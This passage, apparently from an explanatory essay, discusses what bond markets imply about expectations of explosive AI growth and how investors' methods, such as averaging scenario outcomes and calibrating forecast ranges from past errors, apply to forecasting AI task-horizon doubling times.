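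In an efficient market, other investors should be able to profit from that neglect. Anyone who expects much higher rates can bet against long-term bonds, and a ten-year bond of the kind described above loses about 10% of its value when its yield rises by one point. But such a bet may be expensive to hold for years while other investors remain unconvinced, and the winnings are no use to someone who expects extinction. People who fear losing their jobs to AI may also save more, which would push rates down. The lack of a sharp rise in real rates is therefore some evidence that most investors don't expect explosive growth soon, but much weaker evidence that they are right.

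### Planning with an uncertain growth rate

Investors are used to planning without knowing how fast their money will grow, and some of their methods carry over to AI. One is Farmer and Lafond's formula for forecast errors. Another is to average the outcomes of different scenarios instead of their growth rates. Suppose the time horizon is equally likely to double every four months or every eight. After two years it would be 64 times as long in the first case and 8 times as long in the second, for an average of 36. Averaging the number of doublings first gives 4.5 doublings, or a factor of about 23. The higher figure matters to a government preparing for damage that grows in proportion to the horizon, while the lower one is a better guide to the middle of the range.

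Research on investors also suggests basing the width of a forecast's range on past errors. When Chen and colleagues asked GPT-4o for ranges that should contain a share's return 80% of the time, the ranges contained it only 69% of the time. Ranges taken from the share's past returns did so 78% of the time. Earlier surveys had found that finance executives were even more overconfident. AI forecasters have far fewer past results to use, but they can still check how often earlier ranges contained the outcome and widen the next ones accordingly.

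None of these methods provides the doubling times of four and eight months. An analyst can study a century of share returns, but someone forecasting AI has to estimate the rate from tests of the models and how quickly compute, money and research are growing.
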